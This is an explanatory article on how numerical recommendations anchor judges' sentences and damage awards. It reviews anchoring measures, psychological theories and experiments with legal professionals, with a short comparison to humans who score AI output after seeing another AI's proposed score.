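# How numerical recommendations anchor judges and other expert reviewers under time pressure

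## What is anchoring, and which numbers do judges and AI reviewers see first?

Anchoring is the tendency to make numerical judgments close to a number seen beforehand. It matters in criminal courts because a judge has to turn an account of a crime into months of prison, and usually hears someone else's figure first. That figure may be a prosecutor's request, a range from a guideline table, or a probation officer's recommendation. People who check an AI system's output can be in a similar position when a second AI system has already scored it. Psychologists and legal scholars have studied anchoring in court for decades.

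The standard demonstration comes from two psychologists, Tversky and Kahneman, in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 article in the journal *Science*. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the share of African countries among United Nations members, in percent, was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. In the group that got 10, the median estimate was 25 percent. In the group that got 65, it was 45 percent. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. (Retellings differ on the details. The New Republic carried an account in which the experimenters had rigged the wheel to stop at 10 or 65, and some legal writing gives the numbers as 65 and 20.)

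A spin of the wheel holds no information about Africa, so the entire 20-point gap between the groups is error. Most numbers that people see before a decision do hold some information. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, give the example of a new car's sticker price, which buyers expect to beat but which is still a good first estimate of what they will pay. Moving toward the sticker price is therefore sensible, up to a point. An *anchor* is a number seen before a judgment that may pull the judgment toward it. The *anchoring effect* is the shift toward the anchor beyond what the anchor's information justifies.

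Even a number that nobody has proposed can be an anchor. In one experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues recount, students added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, said whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after the resulting year, and then guessed the year of his defeat. Students with higher digits tended to guess later years. The term *recommendation* is narrower and means a number or verdict that someone proposes to a decision-maker, who can reject it.

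People can also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, and the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman inferred that the students multiplied the first few terms and adjusted too little from that partial result. Both groups had the same time limit, so the result does not show how much time pressure contributed.

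The United Nations question still produces an anchoring effect. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked a representative sample of 2,058 Americans for the number of African member countries instead of the percentage. The average answer was 26.4 with an anchor of 12 and 48.2 with an anchor of 65.

### How to measure the pull

A gap of 20 points means little until one knows how far apart the anchors were. Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a measure in 1995 that takes this into account, the *anchoring index*:

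anchoring index = (median answer of the high-anchor group − median answer of the low-anchor group) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10), or about 0.36. For Toubia and colleagues' averages, it is about 0.41.

According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked 53 of their 156 Berkeley students to estimate 15 uncertain quantities with no anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for the other 103 students. The anchors were thus high or low but not absurd, like most figures a lawyer would put to a judge. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) report that the average anchoring index in that study was 0.49, compared with 0.61 in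 their own experiment.

Their experiment ran in a mobile game whose players predict things like flight times and share prices. Players could unlock a hint that was randomly either a high or a low figure, such as the longest or shortest duration of the same flight over ten days. The hints were all true, and a sensible player should give them some weight, so only part of the movement measured by the index of 0.61 is an anchoring effect in the sense defined above. On twelve further questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the fact with an invented prediction attributed to a member of the game's team, and these predictions moved players' answers more than the facts had. This suggests that a number may have more influence when it is presented as someone's opinion, though the two sets of questions were different.

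The same arithmetic applies to sentencing. Suppose two groups of judges read the same burglary file, except that the prosecutor demands 12 months in one version and 36 in the other. The first group's median sentence is 16 months and the second group's is 24. The index is (24 − 16) ÷ (36 − 12), or 0.33, so the median sentences differ by one month for every three months' difference in the demands. If the experimenter picked the two demands by tossing a coin, the eight-month gap is error, but if a real prosecutor had asked for 36 months because of something the file left out, some of the gap might be justified.

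Studies of real courts rarely have two groups with two fixed anchors, so they measure *pass-through*, the share of a change in the recommendation that appears in the final decision. Zero means that the judge ignored the change, and 1 means that the judge copied it. Suppose a probation officer recommends 30 months where a slightly different reading of the rules would have produced 24, and the judge therefore imposes 27 months instead of 25. Two of the six extra months have passed through, which is again 0.33. Pass-through may differ between small and large changes. In Yasseri and Reher's game, the answers moved further as the two hints moved apart, but then levelled off.

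Experimental papers more often report an *effect size*, *d*, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) within the groups. In the burglary example, if the averages are also 16 and 24 months and the standard deviation is 10 months, *d* is 0.8. If the judges within each group agreed more closely and the standard deviation were 4 months, *d* would be 2, even though the anchors still moved the sentences by eight months. A large *d* can therefore come from a large shift in sentences or from close agreement within each group, and readers need the standard deviation to convert it to months.

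*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, a 2021 meta-analysis by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, some with legal training and some without. The average effect size (*d*) was 0.58 in studies with a control group and 0.91 in studies without one. The second figure is probably higher because a study without a control group has to compare a high anchor with a low one, which is a wider contrast than an anchor against no anchor. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 puts the average member of the higher group above about 72 percent of the lower group. Bystranowski and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, so the true averages may be smaller.

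Court statistics usually report a different measure, the *concurrence rate*, which is how often the decision matches the recommendation. In another invented example, a judge follows the probation officer in 90 cases out of 100, but would have imposed the same sentence in 85 of those 90 without a recommendation. The recommendation therefore caused five of the decisions. These figures don't show how many of those five were wrong, since the officer may have spotted something that the judge would have missed. A concurrence rate of 90 percent is compatible with a great deal of harmful influence, with no influence, or with influence that improves the sentences.

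### The numbers that reach a judge

Three numbers recur in the research on sentencing, and they differ in who produces them, when the judge sees them and how much legal force they have.

A *party's demand* is the figure one side of a case asks for, usually the prison term the prosecutor requests in a criminal trial or the sum the plaintiff claims in a civil one. The judge reads it in written submissions or hears it in court, and everyone there knows that the party making it has an interest in the outcome. In ordinary American and German sentencing, the judge may refuse the request. The defence can answer with a lower figure, which gives the judge a second anchor in the same hearing.

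A *guideline range* is the minimum and maximum sentence that a guideline table gives for an offence and a criminal record. The United States Sentencing Commission, an agency that Congress created in 1984, writes the table for the American federal courts. The probation officer calculates each defendant's range, and the judge must make sure that it is correct. Federal ranges were binding in all but very limited circumstances until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory in *United States v. Booker*. According to U.S. Courts' *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, judges must calculate and consider the range but may impose any sentence that Congress has authorised. The guidelines used to list formal grounds for "departures" from the range, a term common in older research. The Federal Docket, a website on federal criminal law, reports that the edition in force since November 2025 has dropped them.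 Most American states have no sentencing guidelines.

A *presentence recommendation* comes from the probation officer, who is supposed to be neutral. The officer interviews the defendant, checks records, contacts the lawyers and sometimes the victim, and writes a *presentence report* on the offence and the offender. In federal cases the report also includes the guideline calculation, and the judge receives it at least seven days before sentencing. The officer submits the recommendation with the report as a separate document, proposing a term of custody, a period of supervision and any fine, and giving reasons, but the judge does not have to follow it.

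Both sides see the federal report and can object to it, but a court may withhold the officer's recommendation from them. The local rules of the Southern District of Texas, published by U.S. Courts, keep the recommendation confidential unless the sentencing judge orders otherwise. Under such a rule, the defence can challenge the prosecutor's figure and the guideline calculation, but may have to argue against a recommended sentence without knowing what it is.

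Most scholarship on sentencing looks at federal practice, but federal courts handle only around six percent of American felony convictions. O'Leary (2024), in *Supervising Sentencing*, surveyed the state courts, which handle the rest. In nearly every state, an officer of the agency that supervises people on probation and parole writes the presentence report, which is often the judge's main source of information about the defendant and the crime. The officer who selects the facts therefore also recommends the sentence in states that ask for a recommendation. This makes anchoring hard to measure, because when a judge's sentence is close to the officer's figure, the figure may have influenced the judge, or the officer's account of the case may have already persuaded the judge to give a similar sentence.

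The number a judge sees first depends on the court. A federal judge will normally have read a guideline range, and often a recommendation, days before the lawyers speak in court. In a court with no guidelines and no presentence report, the prosecutor's demand may be the first figure anyone mentions.

### The person who checks an AI system

AI systems produce more work than people can read closely, and some of it is too hard for the person in charge to judge alone. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that help people supervise such work. One of the simplest is to have a second AI system examine the work first and pass its opinion to a human *reviewer*, who scores, approves or rejects the work.

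Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about their insurance, and a reviewer has to score 200 of its answers. For each one, the screen shows the customer's question, the assistant's answer, and a quality score proposed by another AI model, such as 8 out of 10, with two lines of explanation. Below that is an empty box for the reviewer's own score. The reviewer can enter any number without having to justify it.

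The 8 is an anchor, and it is also a recommendation because the reviewer can reject it. In court, it most resembles the probation officer's proposal, because both come with reasons from a source that has gone through the file and has no declared side. It can mislead the reviewer in two ways. Suppose the answer deserves a 4, and the reviewer would have given it a 4 without seeing a score. A reviewer who notices the faults but types 6 has rejected the recommendation and still moved halfway toward it, which is anchoring. A reviewer who types 8 without checking a policy clause that would have exposed the mistake shows *automation bias*, which means accepting a machine's output when checking it would have shown it to be wrong. In a log that recorded only whether the two scores matched, the second reviewer's error would show up, but the first reviewer would appear independent.

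Courts are a useful comparison for this kind of work because judges are experts who make many consequential decisions. O'Leary puts the number of American adults on probation or parole at 3.8 million, and a judge chose the sentence for nearly all of them. Judges also seldom find out whether they were right. A defendant's later conduct is weak evidence of whether 24 months was better than 30, and appeals, when they happen, come late and mostly concern the law. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that judges are measuring a correct sentence at all. They think judges construct the number case by case from whatever the context supplies. A reviewer who rates an answer's helpfulness is in much the same position, although one who checks code can at least test it by running it.

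The comparison is weaker in other respects, because a judge hears a defence lawyer argue for a different number, sits in public and can face an appeal, while the insurance reviewer has only the screen. Reviewers might still anchor even if they got quick feedback. Yasseri and Reher's players learned how accurate each of their predictions had been, yet regular players followed the hints about as closely as casual ones did. But those hints were true, so the players may have had little reason to stop following them.

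## Why does a number pull a judgment, and when is following it reasonable?

A number can pull people's estimates toward it whether it is a true hint or the random result of a wheel of fortune. Psychologists have three main explanations for this, and each places the error at a different stage of judgment. The difference matters in court because a judge whose sentence is too close to the prosecutor's demand may have misjudged the crime, or may have judged it well and then chosen the wrong number of months.

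### Insufficient adjustment

The oldest explanation, Tversky and Kahneman's, is that a person starts at the anchor, decides whether the answer lies above or below it, and moves in that direction until a value seems plausible. Many values usually seem plausible, so the search ends at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor. If a judge thinks that anything from 15 to 25 months would suit a burglary, she stops at 25 when the demand is 36 months and at 15 when it is 12.

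If people adjust from an anchor but stop too early, paying them for accuracy should make them adjust further. In most experiments it didn't, and many psychologists concluded that people do not adjust at all from a number someone else gives them. Epley and Gilovich (2001), in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic*, defended the adjustment explanation only for anchors that people think of themselves. For instance, someone guessing when George Washington became president may start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and work forward.

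Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offered another explanation for why payment failed to reduce anchoring. People who don't know which side of the anchor the answer is on may worry that they have already moved too far from it, and trying harder may send them back toward it. To test this, they gave 249 students ten questions, such as the length of the Mississippi, each with an anchor above or below the truth. They told some students which side the answer was on, and offered some a $100 prize for the most accurate answers. The prize reduced the anchoring effect on all ten questions among students who knew the direction, but made no reliable difference among the others. Students who knew the direction also had a lower average anchoring index, 0.32 against 0.51, probably in part because they no longer moved the wrong way.

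This is good evidence that effort can carry people away from an anchor. It is weaker evidence that they travel step by step in one direction, and a recent set of experiments in the journal *Meta-Psychology* went after that part of the theory. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, put it in a formula:

distance from the anchor after time t = steps completed by time t × size of each step

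If people start at the anchor and move away from it in steps, anyone who has to answer before finishing those steps should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four studies with 898 participants in total, and published their plans before collecting the data. In the largest study, 368 people estimated quantities such as the height of the tallest redwood after seeing what they believed was another participant's answer. Those with a seven-second limit took 4.2 seconds on average and those without one took 9.9, but the anchoring effect was not significantly larger in the hurried group. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

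Röseler and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence that people adjust in only one direction over time. They infer this from the lack of a time effect, because none of the studies recorded the steps themselves, and people in a hurry might take the same steps faster. Two of the studies also had people answer in unusual ways (clicking on a line, or choosing between two options) and found no general pull toward the anchor, so there was no pull for time pressure to strengthen. The other two are the better test. Röseler and colleagues would keep a version of the theory in which people move away from the anchor and then partly back, so haste need not make the pull stronger. Simmons and colleagues had seen something similar when they offered students a prize for revising their answers. The students moved further from implausible anchors but tended to drift back toward plausible ones.

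### Selective accessibility

Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, proposed that an anchor changes which facts come to mind. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles imagines that it is 3,000 miles long and looks for knowledge that fits, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. If the anchor is 200 miles, thinking about Louisiana is enough. These facts are then easier to recall when the person estimates the length. Similarly, a judge considering 36 months for a burglary might think of the victim's fear, while one considering 12 might think of the guilty plea. Later experiments with dice tested this idea on legal professionals.

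In their first study, Strack and Mussweiler asked students whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, or than 25 metres in the low-anchor group. Some students then estimated the gate's height and others its width. Half of the 32 students got similar questions about Cologne Cathedral, and some started with a width or a length. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when both questions concerned the same dimension, but by only 0.24 when the dimension changed. If the number alone had caused the effect, it should have shifted width estimates about as much as height estimates. Each condition had only about eight students, so the true difference could be a good deal smaller.

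Later tests have not supported this explanation. FORRT's entry on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000), in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, which failed. In that attempt, Harris and colleagues (2019) ran the original test in four experiments and a different method in a fifth, and found no evidence of selective accessibility in any of them. Röseler and colleagues regard the explanation as falsified. That may go too far, because Harris and colleagues also thought that the original test had a shaky theoretical basis. If so, its failure weakens the support for the explanation without showing that the mechanism is absent.

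### Scale distortion

The third explanation, which Frederick and Mochon put forward in 2012, is that the anchor changes how large other numbers feel without changing the person's view of the case. A judge who wants to give a moderately severe sentence for a burglary will find 20 months short after considering 36 months, so she will choose something longer. If she has considered 12 months instead, 20 months will seem long.

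Scale distortion fits legal decisions well, because the law rarely fixes how many months a given degree of blame deserves. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a theory of punitive damages in which jurors largely agree on how outrageous the defendant's conduct was and how harshly to punish it, but diverge when they have to name a sum in dollars. They also cite experiments by Chapman and Bornstein in which a higher claim raised the award without changing participants' views of how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Scale distortion predicts this result, but the same pattern would appear if participants took the claim as a guide to the going rate for such injuries.

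The best-known evidence in favour comes from Mochon and Frederick, who found that people's estimates of a giraffe's weight shifted after they had estimated a raccoon's weight, but not after they had estimated a tricycle's. Thinking about a raccoon seems unlikely to bring facts about giraffes to mind.

Bahník (2021) recounts that finding in *Anchoring without scale distortion* and tests the explanation. If an anchor works by distorting a scale, other numbers on the same scale should soon override it. He had 512 people in Prague generate a random number between 1 and 1,000 on a simulated slot machine and say whether an object such as the Eiffel Tower was larger or smaller than that number in metres. They did this for thirteen objects before estimating the size of any of them, so twelve other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate. Even so, estimates were about 234 metres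 higher with the highest possible anchor than with the lowest, and a participant's previous answer made little difference.

The scale distortion theory could still be correct if people remembered their anchors or treated each object as having its own scale. But scale distortion is probably not the main cause of anchoring in the standard experiment, in which people compare a quantity with a number and then estimate the quantity.

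None of the three explanations fits all the results, and there are others. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds a reluctance to give extreme answers. More than one cause may operate in the same decision. In psychologist Reid Hastie's model of legal verdicts, as summarised by Bystranowski and colleagues, the decision-maker adjusts too little for each aggravating or mitigating fact and more easily recalls facts that match the anchor.

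### How much weight a recommendation deserves

Simple arithmetic can show how much movement toward a recommendation is sensible. Treat the final judgment as a weighted average:

final judgment = w × recommendation + (1 − w) × own estimate

Here *w*, a number from 0 to 1, is the weight on the recommendation. The best weight depends on how accurate the two numbers are. Statisticians measure this by the *error variance*, the average squared distance from the right answer, and call one divided by the error variance the *precision*. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the weight that makes the final judgment most accurate is:

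best w = precision of the recommendation ÷ (precision of the recommendation + precision of the own estimate)

Courts have no right answers to measure errors against, and Rachlinski and colleagues doubt that any could exist. A workable substitute for a right answer is the average sentence that a large panel of judges would choose if each had plenty of time with the file and saw no recommendation.

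Suppose a judge would give 20 months on the evidence alone, and a probation officer recommends 30. The judge's own estimates in such cases typically miss the panel's average by 6 months, and the officer's miss it by 12. The error variances are 36 and 144, so the best weight on the recommendation is (1/144) ÷ (1/144 + 1/36) = 0.2. The judge should therefore give 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 20 = 22 months.

If she gives 25 months instead, her actual weight is 0.5. She has moved five months toward the recommendation, and two of the five are justified. The other three are anchoring error:

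anchoring error = (actual w − best w) × (recommendation − own estimate) = (0.5 − 0.2) × (30 − 20) = 3 months

Over many such cases, a weight of 0.2 would reduce her typical error from 6 months to about 5.4. A weight of 0.5 would raise it to about 6.7, so she would do better to ignore the officer. The break-even weight is 0.4, and under these assumptions it is always twice the best weight. A judge can therefore anchor somewhat and still gain from seeing the recommendation.

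Real recommendations often violate these assumptions. A prosecutor who habitually asks for more than the case deserves is not right on average, and the judge should subtract the usual excess before giving the demand any weight. Independence is a bigger problem for presentence recommendations. If the officer overlooked a fact that should have shortened the sentence, the officer's figure will be too high, and so will the judge's own estimate, because the report omits the fact too. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the best weight in the example falls from 0.2 to zero, meaning that the recommendation adds nothing to what the judge already knew from the report.

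Pass-through measures the weight, w, that the judge actually gives the officer's figure. If chance alone raises that figure by ten months, the judge's own estimate stays the same and the sentence rises by 10 × w months. Working out the best weight requires other evidence, and without it a pass-through of 0.33 might be too high, about right or, quite possibly, too low. Röseler and colleagues note that research on advice typically finds that people discount what others tell them in favour of their own opinion.

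### Following a number for the sake of the institution

A judge may also follow a recommendation that has not changed her mind. She still thinks 20 months is right, but she imposes 24 because that is the bottom of the guideline range. This is *institutional deference*, which means following a number because of its position in the legal system. Unlike an anchored judge, she can say what she would have done without the number.

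A judge may follow a recommended range to avoid being reversed. If she expects an appeals court to look harder at sentences outside the range, staying inside it protects her decision, whatever she thinks of the range. She may also follow it to avoid extra work. If she has to justify a departure in writing but can impose the recommended sentence with a line or two, she has a reason to follow the recommendation that has nothing to do with its accuracy. Both motives can lead a judge to impose a sentence she considers wrong.

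Consistency is a better reason to defer. Federal law requires judges to consider the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants, and Rachlinski and colleagues describe guidelines as a limit on the harm that erratic judgment can do. If two judges would give the same burglar 16 and 28 months, but both see a guideline figure of 24 and give it a weight of 0.5, they impose 20 and 26, and the gap between them shrinks from twelve months to six. This happens even if the figure is a poor one, as long as both judges see the same figure. Prosecutors' demands can increase disparity, because two judges who would otherwise give the same sentence may hear different figures.

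A judge may be right to defer to a guideline even when the resulting sentence is a little worse for the defendant in front of her. Whether she is right depends on how bad the guideline is, and measuring how closely judges follow it doesn't show how bad it is.

### What different numbers should do

Different reasons for following a number lead to different expectations about how a judge will respond when the number is worthless, when it is informative, and when the judge knows it is wrong.

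| Reason for the pull | Number the judge knows is random | Informative number | Number the judge knows is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Pull, if the number lies outside the range she finds plausible | Pull beyond the best weight | Pull, but weaker if she knows the direction of the error and tries hard |
| Selective accessibility | Pull, if she compares the case with the number | Pull beyond the best weight | Pull, if she considered the number before she learned of the error |
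| Scale distortion | Pull, if the number is on the same scale | Pull beyond the best weight | Pull, with no change in her view of the crime |
| Sensible use of advice | No pull | Pull equal to the best weight | No pull, unless she can correct the error |
| Institutional deference | No pull | Pull that depends on the number's legal standing | Pull only if departing from it is still costly |

The explanations differ most clearly when the judge knows the number is random, because only the three psychological ones predict that her judgment will move toward it. If an experimenter secretly draws the prosecutor's demand at random, a sensible judge will still give it some weight, since real prosecutors usually have grounds for their figures. The resulting difference in sentences between groups of judges is error, but it does not show that the judges reasoned badly.

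When a number is informative, whether following it is reasonable depends on how far it moves the judgment. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, a 2025 survey, asked researchers to rate papers they had cited. The numbers they saw included the papers' citation counts and access codes unrelated to quality. Both affected the ratings. The influence of the access codes was plainly an error, but the citation counts may have improved the ratings.

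A number known to be wrong can still be useful if the size and direction of the error are known. If a court finds that an arithmetic error made a guideline range six months too high, the judge can subtract six months and use the corrected range. If she learns only that the range is unreliable, she should give it less weight or none. How people respond to obviously wrong numbers is less clear. According to Bystranowski and colleagues, some studies found that an absurdly high claim reduced the plaintiff's credibility and led to a lower award, while others found that awards rose even with extreme claims.

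All three psychological explanations can predict a pull in every column of the table, so the table does little to separate them and other measurements are needed. If the anchor works by affecting which facts come to mind, judges who have seen a high demand should recall more aggravating facts. If it distorts the scale, they should recall the same facts as other judges, rate the crime as equally serious, and differ only in the number of months they impose. If judges adjust too little from the anchor, telling them whether the demand is too high or too low should help, provided they have a reason to make the effort.

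## Do suggested numbers move experienced judges in experiments?

Researchers have tested whether a suggested number changes the sentences that working judges choose. Much as in the burglary example, they randomly assigned judges to read versions of a case file that differed in a single number. All of these experiments used hypothetical cases.

### Prosecutors, a journalist and dice

Working in Germany, the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran the best-known experiments on prison sentences. With help from legal experts, they wrote two criminal cases, one about an alleged rape and the other about a woman caught shoplifting from a supermarket for the twelfth time. As Englich explains in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), participants read witness statements, expert opinions and the relevant parts of the penal code, and they considered the material realistic and complete.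 Experienced judges' decisions in the rape case still ranged from acquittal to five and a half years in prison, which left room for a suggested number to influence them.

Englich and Mussweiler published the first three experiments in 2001. In one, 19 trial judges read the rape case and learned that the prosecutor had demanded a sentence of either 2 or 34 months. These judges averaged about nine months' experience, according to InThinking, a website for teachers. Another experiment used 16 judges who averaged more than 15 years' experience. They had good reason to ignore the demand, because it came from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that judges who considered the student's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered 12 months.

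In the first experiment of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), legal professionals imagined that a journalist had phoned during a break in the rape trial and asked whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year. For a second group, the figure was three years. The next two experiments used the shoplifting case, with a demand of 3 or 9 months on probation. In one, the experimenters told judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience that the demand was a random number. In the last experiment, junior lawyers threw dice that were loaded to give 3 or 9, then wrote the result on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand.

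| Source of the number | Participants | Anchors (months) | Average sentences (months) | Anchoring index | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | 19 new judges | 2 and 34 | 18.8 and 28.7 | 0.31 | 1.58 |
| Student as prosecutor | 16 experienced judges | 12 and 34 | 28.0 and 35.8 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Journalist | 42 legal professionals | 12 and 36 | 25.4 and 33.4 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Random number | 39 judges and prosecutors | 3 and 9 | 4.0 and 6.1 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
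| Dice | 52 junior lawyers | 3 and 9 | 5.3 and 7.8 | 0.42 | 0.80 |

The index here uses averages in place of medians. In all five experiments, the sentences differed by roughly a third of the difference between the anchors, and dice moved them about as much as a prosecutor did. Most of the lawyers who threw the dice knew that the result should not count, and 79 percent told the experimenters afterwards that it had been irrelevant to their decision. Englich suggests that some of the other 21 percent had noticed its influence and were admitting it.

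The 16 experienced judges were split into two groups of about eight, so one or two severe judges in one group could have produced much of the gap. In the meta-analysis by Bystranowski and colleagues, which supplies the values of *d* in the table, the 95 percent confidence interval for this result works out at about −0.3 to 2.2, which is compatible with both no effect and a very large one. Five results in the same direction are much harder to attribute to chance, unless other experiments found no effect and went unpublished.

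The procedure may also have exaggerated the effect. Before choosing a sentence, participants usually had to say whether the suggested figure was too high, too low or about right. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, object that no real judge has to do this, and that the effect can disappear without it. They cite an experiment by Englich on trainee lawyers, in which a spectator shouted either "Give him five years" or "Set him free" into the courtroom. Bystranowski and colleagues list two results from that experiment, a *d* of 0.92 in a comparison of 90 people and a *d* of 0.16 in a comparison of 84.

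Across all the legal studies, however, the extra question made less difference. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the average *d* was 1.06 with the question and 0.78 without it, a gap that could be due to chance. In studies that compared an anchor with no anchor, the two averages were almost identical.

### Damages, caps and the previous case

Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich, himself a federal magistrate judge, have run similar experiments on serving judges in the United States, mostly about sums of money. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, their first study, 116 judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and decided how much compensation to award. Some first had to rule on the defendant's motion to dismiss the case, which argued that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear it. The motion had no merit because the injuries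 were so serious.

Judges who saw no motion awarded $1,249,000 on average, and judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* reports this difference as a 29 percent cut. To reject the motion, a judge had to decide that the case was worth more than $75,000, even though nobody had proposed that figure as the right award. Tversky and Kahneman asked for the same kind of comparison after spinning their wheel. Real procedure can therefore sometimes require the comparison that Imhoff and Nickolaus call artificial.

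In 2009 the same team gave an employment case to 82 administrative law judges, who decide disputes inside government agencies. In one version, the plaintiff mentioned what someone in a similar case had won on a television court show. The median award was $6,250 without this remark and $50,000 with it. Bystranowski and colleagues put the effect size (*d*) at only 0.69 despite the eightfold gap, because awards for this kind of harm vary greatly even among judges who see the same file.

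The 2015 article by Rachlinski and colleagues reports another experiment with a television award, with about 150 judges in each comparison. The effect was smaller, with a *d* of 0.33 for a low television figure and 0.14 for a high one, and the second result is compatible with no effect. Part of the drop may be because this experiment also tested a way of reducing anchoring. Even so, the result is a reason to expect much less than an eightfold change when another judge hears about a television award.

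The 2015 article covers more than six hundred trial judges in three countries, and some of the anchors it tests are part of ordinary legal work. In one experiment, judges who knew of a legal maximum for damages awarded more than judges who did not. The effect size (*d*) was 0.46 among 112 Canadian judges and 0.95 among 58 American judges. Legislatures set such caps to limit awards, but a cap far above what a judge would otherwise award is also a high anchor.

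In another experiment, judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. Three years and 36 months are the same punishment, so the difference is an error, and it occurred without anyone suggesting a number. This fits the idea that people judge a sentence partly by how large the number feels. The judges' sentences also depended on the order in which they saw the criminal cases. A judge who has just sentenced one offender still has that number in mind when sentencing the next, so banning recommendations would not remove this problem.

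Experienced decision-makers did not respond to anchors consistently. In a study of international arbitrators by Franck, Guthrie, Rachlinski and colleagues, one experiment with 98 participants gave a *d* of 1.75 for a high anchor against a low one. A second experiment gave 0.03 and 0.36 for two such comparisons. A group of 103 bankruptcy judges shifted by a *d* of 0.37 compared with colleagues who saw no anchor, with a confidence interval that just reached zero. One large effect is therefore a poor guide to how experienced decision-makers will respond to a different case and a different number.

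### When the defence names a number too

Most of these experiments gave the judge only one figure. In 2005, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack tested whether a reply from the defence cancels the influence of the prosecutor's demand. In the first part, 42 legal experts took the role of defence lawyer in the rape case after reading that the prosecutor had demanded either 12 or 34 months. Those who had read the higher demand proposed longer sentences for their own client (*d* = 1.25). When asked about their strategy, none said they had tried to move toward the prosecutor's demand. They described strategies such as seeking the lowest possible sentence or rebutting the prosecution's case.

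In the second part, 42 judges and prosecutors all decided the case as judges. Each saw a prosecutor's demand and the defence proposal that one participant in the first part had made in reply. The higher demand again led to longer sentences (*d* = 1.06). A statistical analysis suggested that the demand influenced the judges mainly by changing the defence's proposal. This analysis cannot establish that route by itself, because the demand and the defence's proposal rose and fell together.

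Englich concluded that the right to the last word may hurt defendants, because it lets the prosecutor name the first number. She cites unpublished experiments with Rost from 2006. When the defence spoke first and asked for one month in the shoplifting case, it made no difference whether the prosecutor then asked for three months or nine. When the prosecutor spoke first, the prosecutor's demand influenced sentences as usual. Another experiment varied the quality of the defence's arguments. Participants could tell strong arguments from weak ones, but the difference did not affect their sentences.

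Imhoff and Nickolaus tested the effect of the order of the demands on a much larger group, 475 German law students, and published their predictions and analysis plan in advance. The students read about a man who found his partner kissing another man in a bar and hit the other man over the head with a bottle, killing him. They then read closing speeches from both sides and chose a prison sentence, without being asked to evaluate either demand first.

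| Prosecution's demand (months) | Defence's demand (months) | Average sentence, prosecution first | Average sentence, defence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 89.5 | 87.9 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.9 | 102.6 |
| 153 | 27 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Reversing the order of the demands changed the average sentence by less than two months. The size of the demands had a larger effect, and the defence had at least as much influence as the prosecution. When the prosecution asked for 48 months more, the average sentence rose by 13 to 15 months, and when the defence did, it rose by 17 to 18. In a model of all the sentences, each extra month the prosecution requested added 0.29 months to the sentence, and each extra month the defence requested added 0.37.

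This study is much better evidence on the question of order than the unpublished experiments. It had about 80 people in each group and a preregistered analysis. However, the participants were students and could reread the first demand. Imhoff and Nickolaus reply that a German judge takes notes and has both figures at hand when deciding.

Imhoff and Nickolaus fixed the defence's demands themselves, so they did not test the other half of Englich's argument, that the prosecutor's demand influences the defence's. If a high demand leads real defence lawyers to ask for less leniency, going first could still help the prosecution. They doubt that experienced lawyers would be influenced this way. The evidence that lawyers are influenced comes from one experiment with 42 people.

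The students' sentences also varied more when the prosecution's and defence's demands were further apart, even though the midpoint was the same. When the demands were 30 months apart, the standard deviation of the sentences was 14 months with the demands in one order and 21 in the other. When they were 126 months apart, it was about 30 months in both orders. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students followed the prosecution and others the defence, and that few settled on the middle. If judges do the same, a defendant's sentence will depend more on which judge hears the case when the two sides are far apart.

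Bystranowski and colleagues could not determine how much a competing number reduces anchoring. In studies with a no-anchor group, the average effect was smaller with a competing number (0.40) than without one (0.63). In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, it was larger with a competing number (1.18) than without one (0.84). Both comparisons rest on few results.

### The average effect, and what may be missing from it

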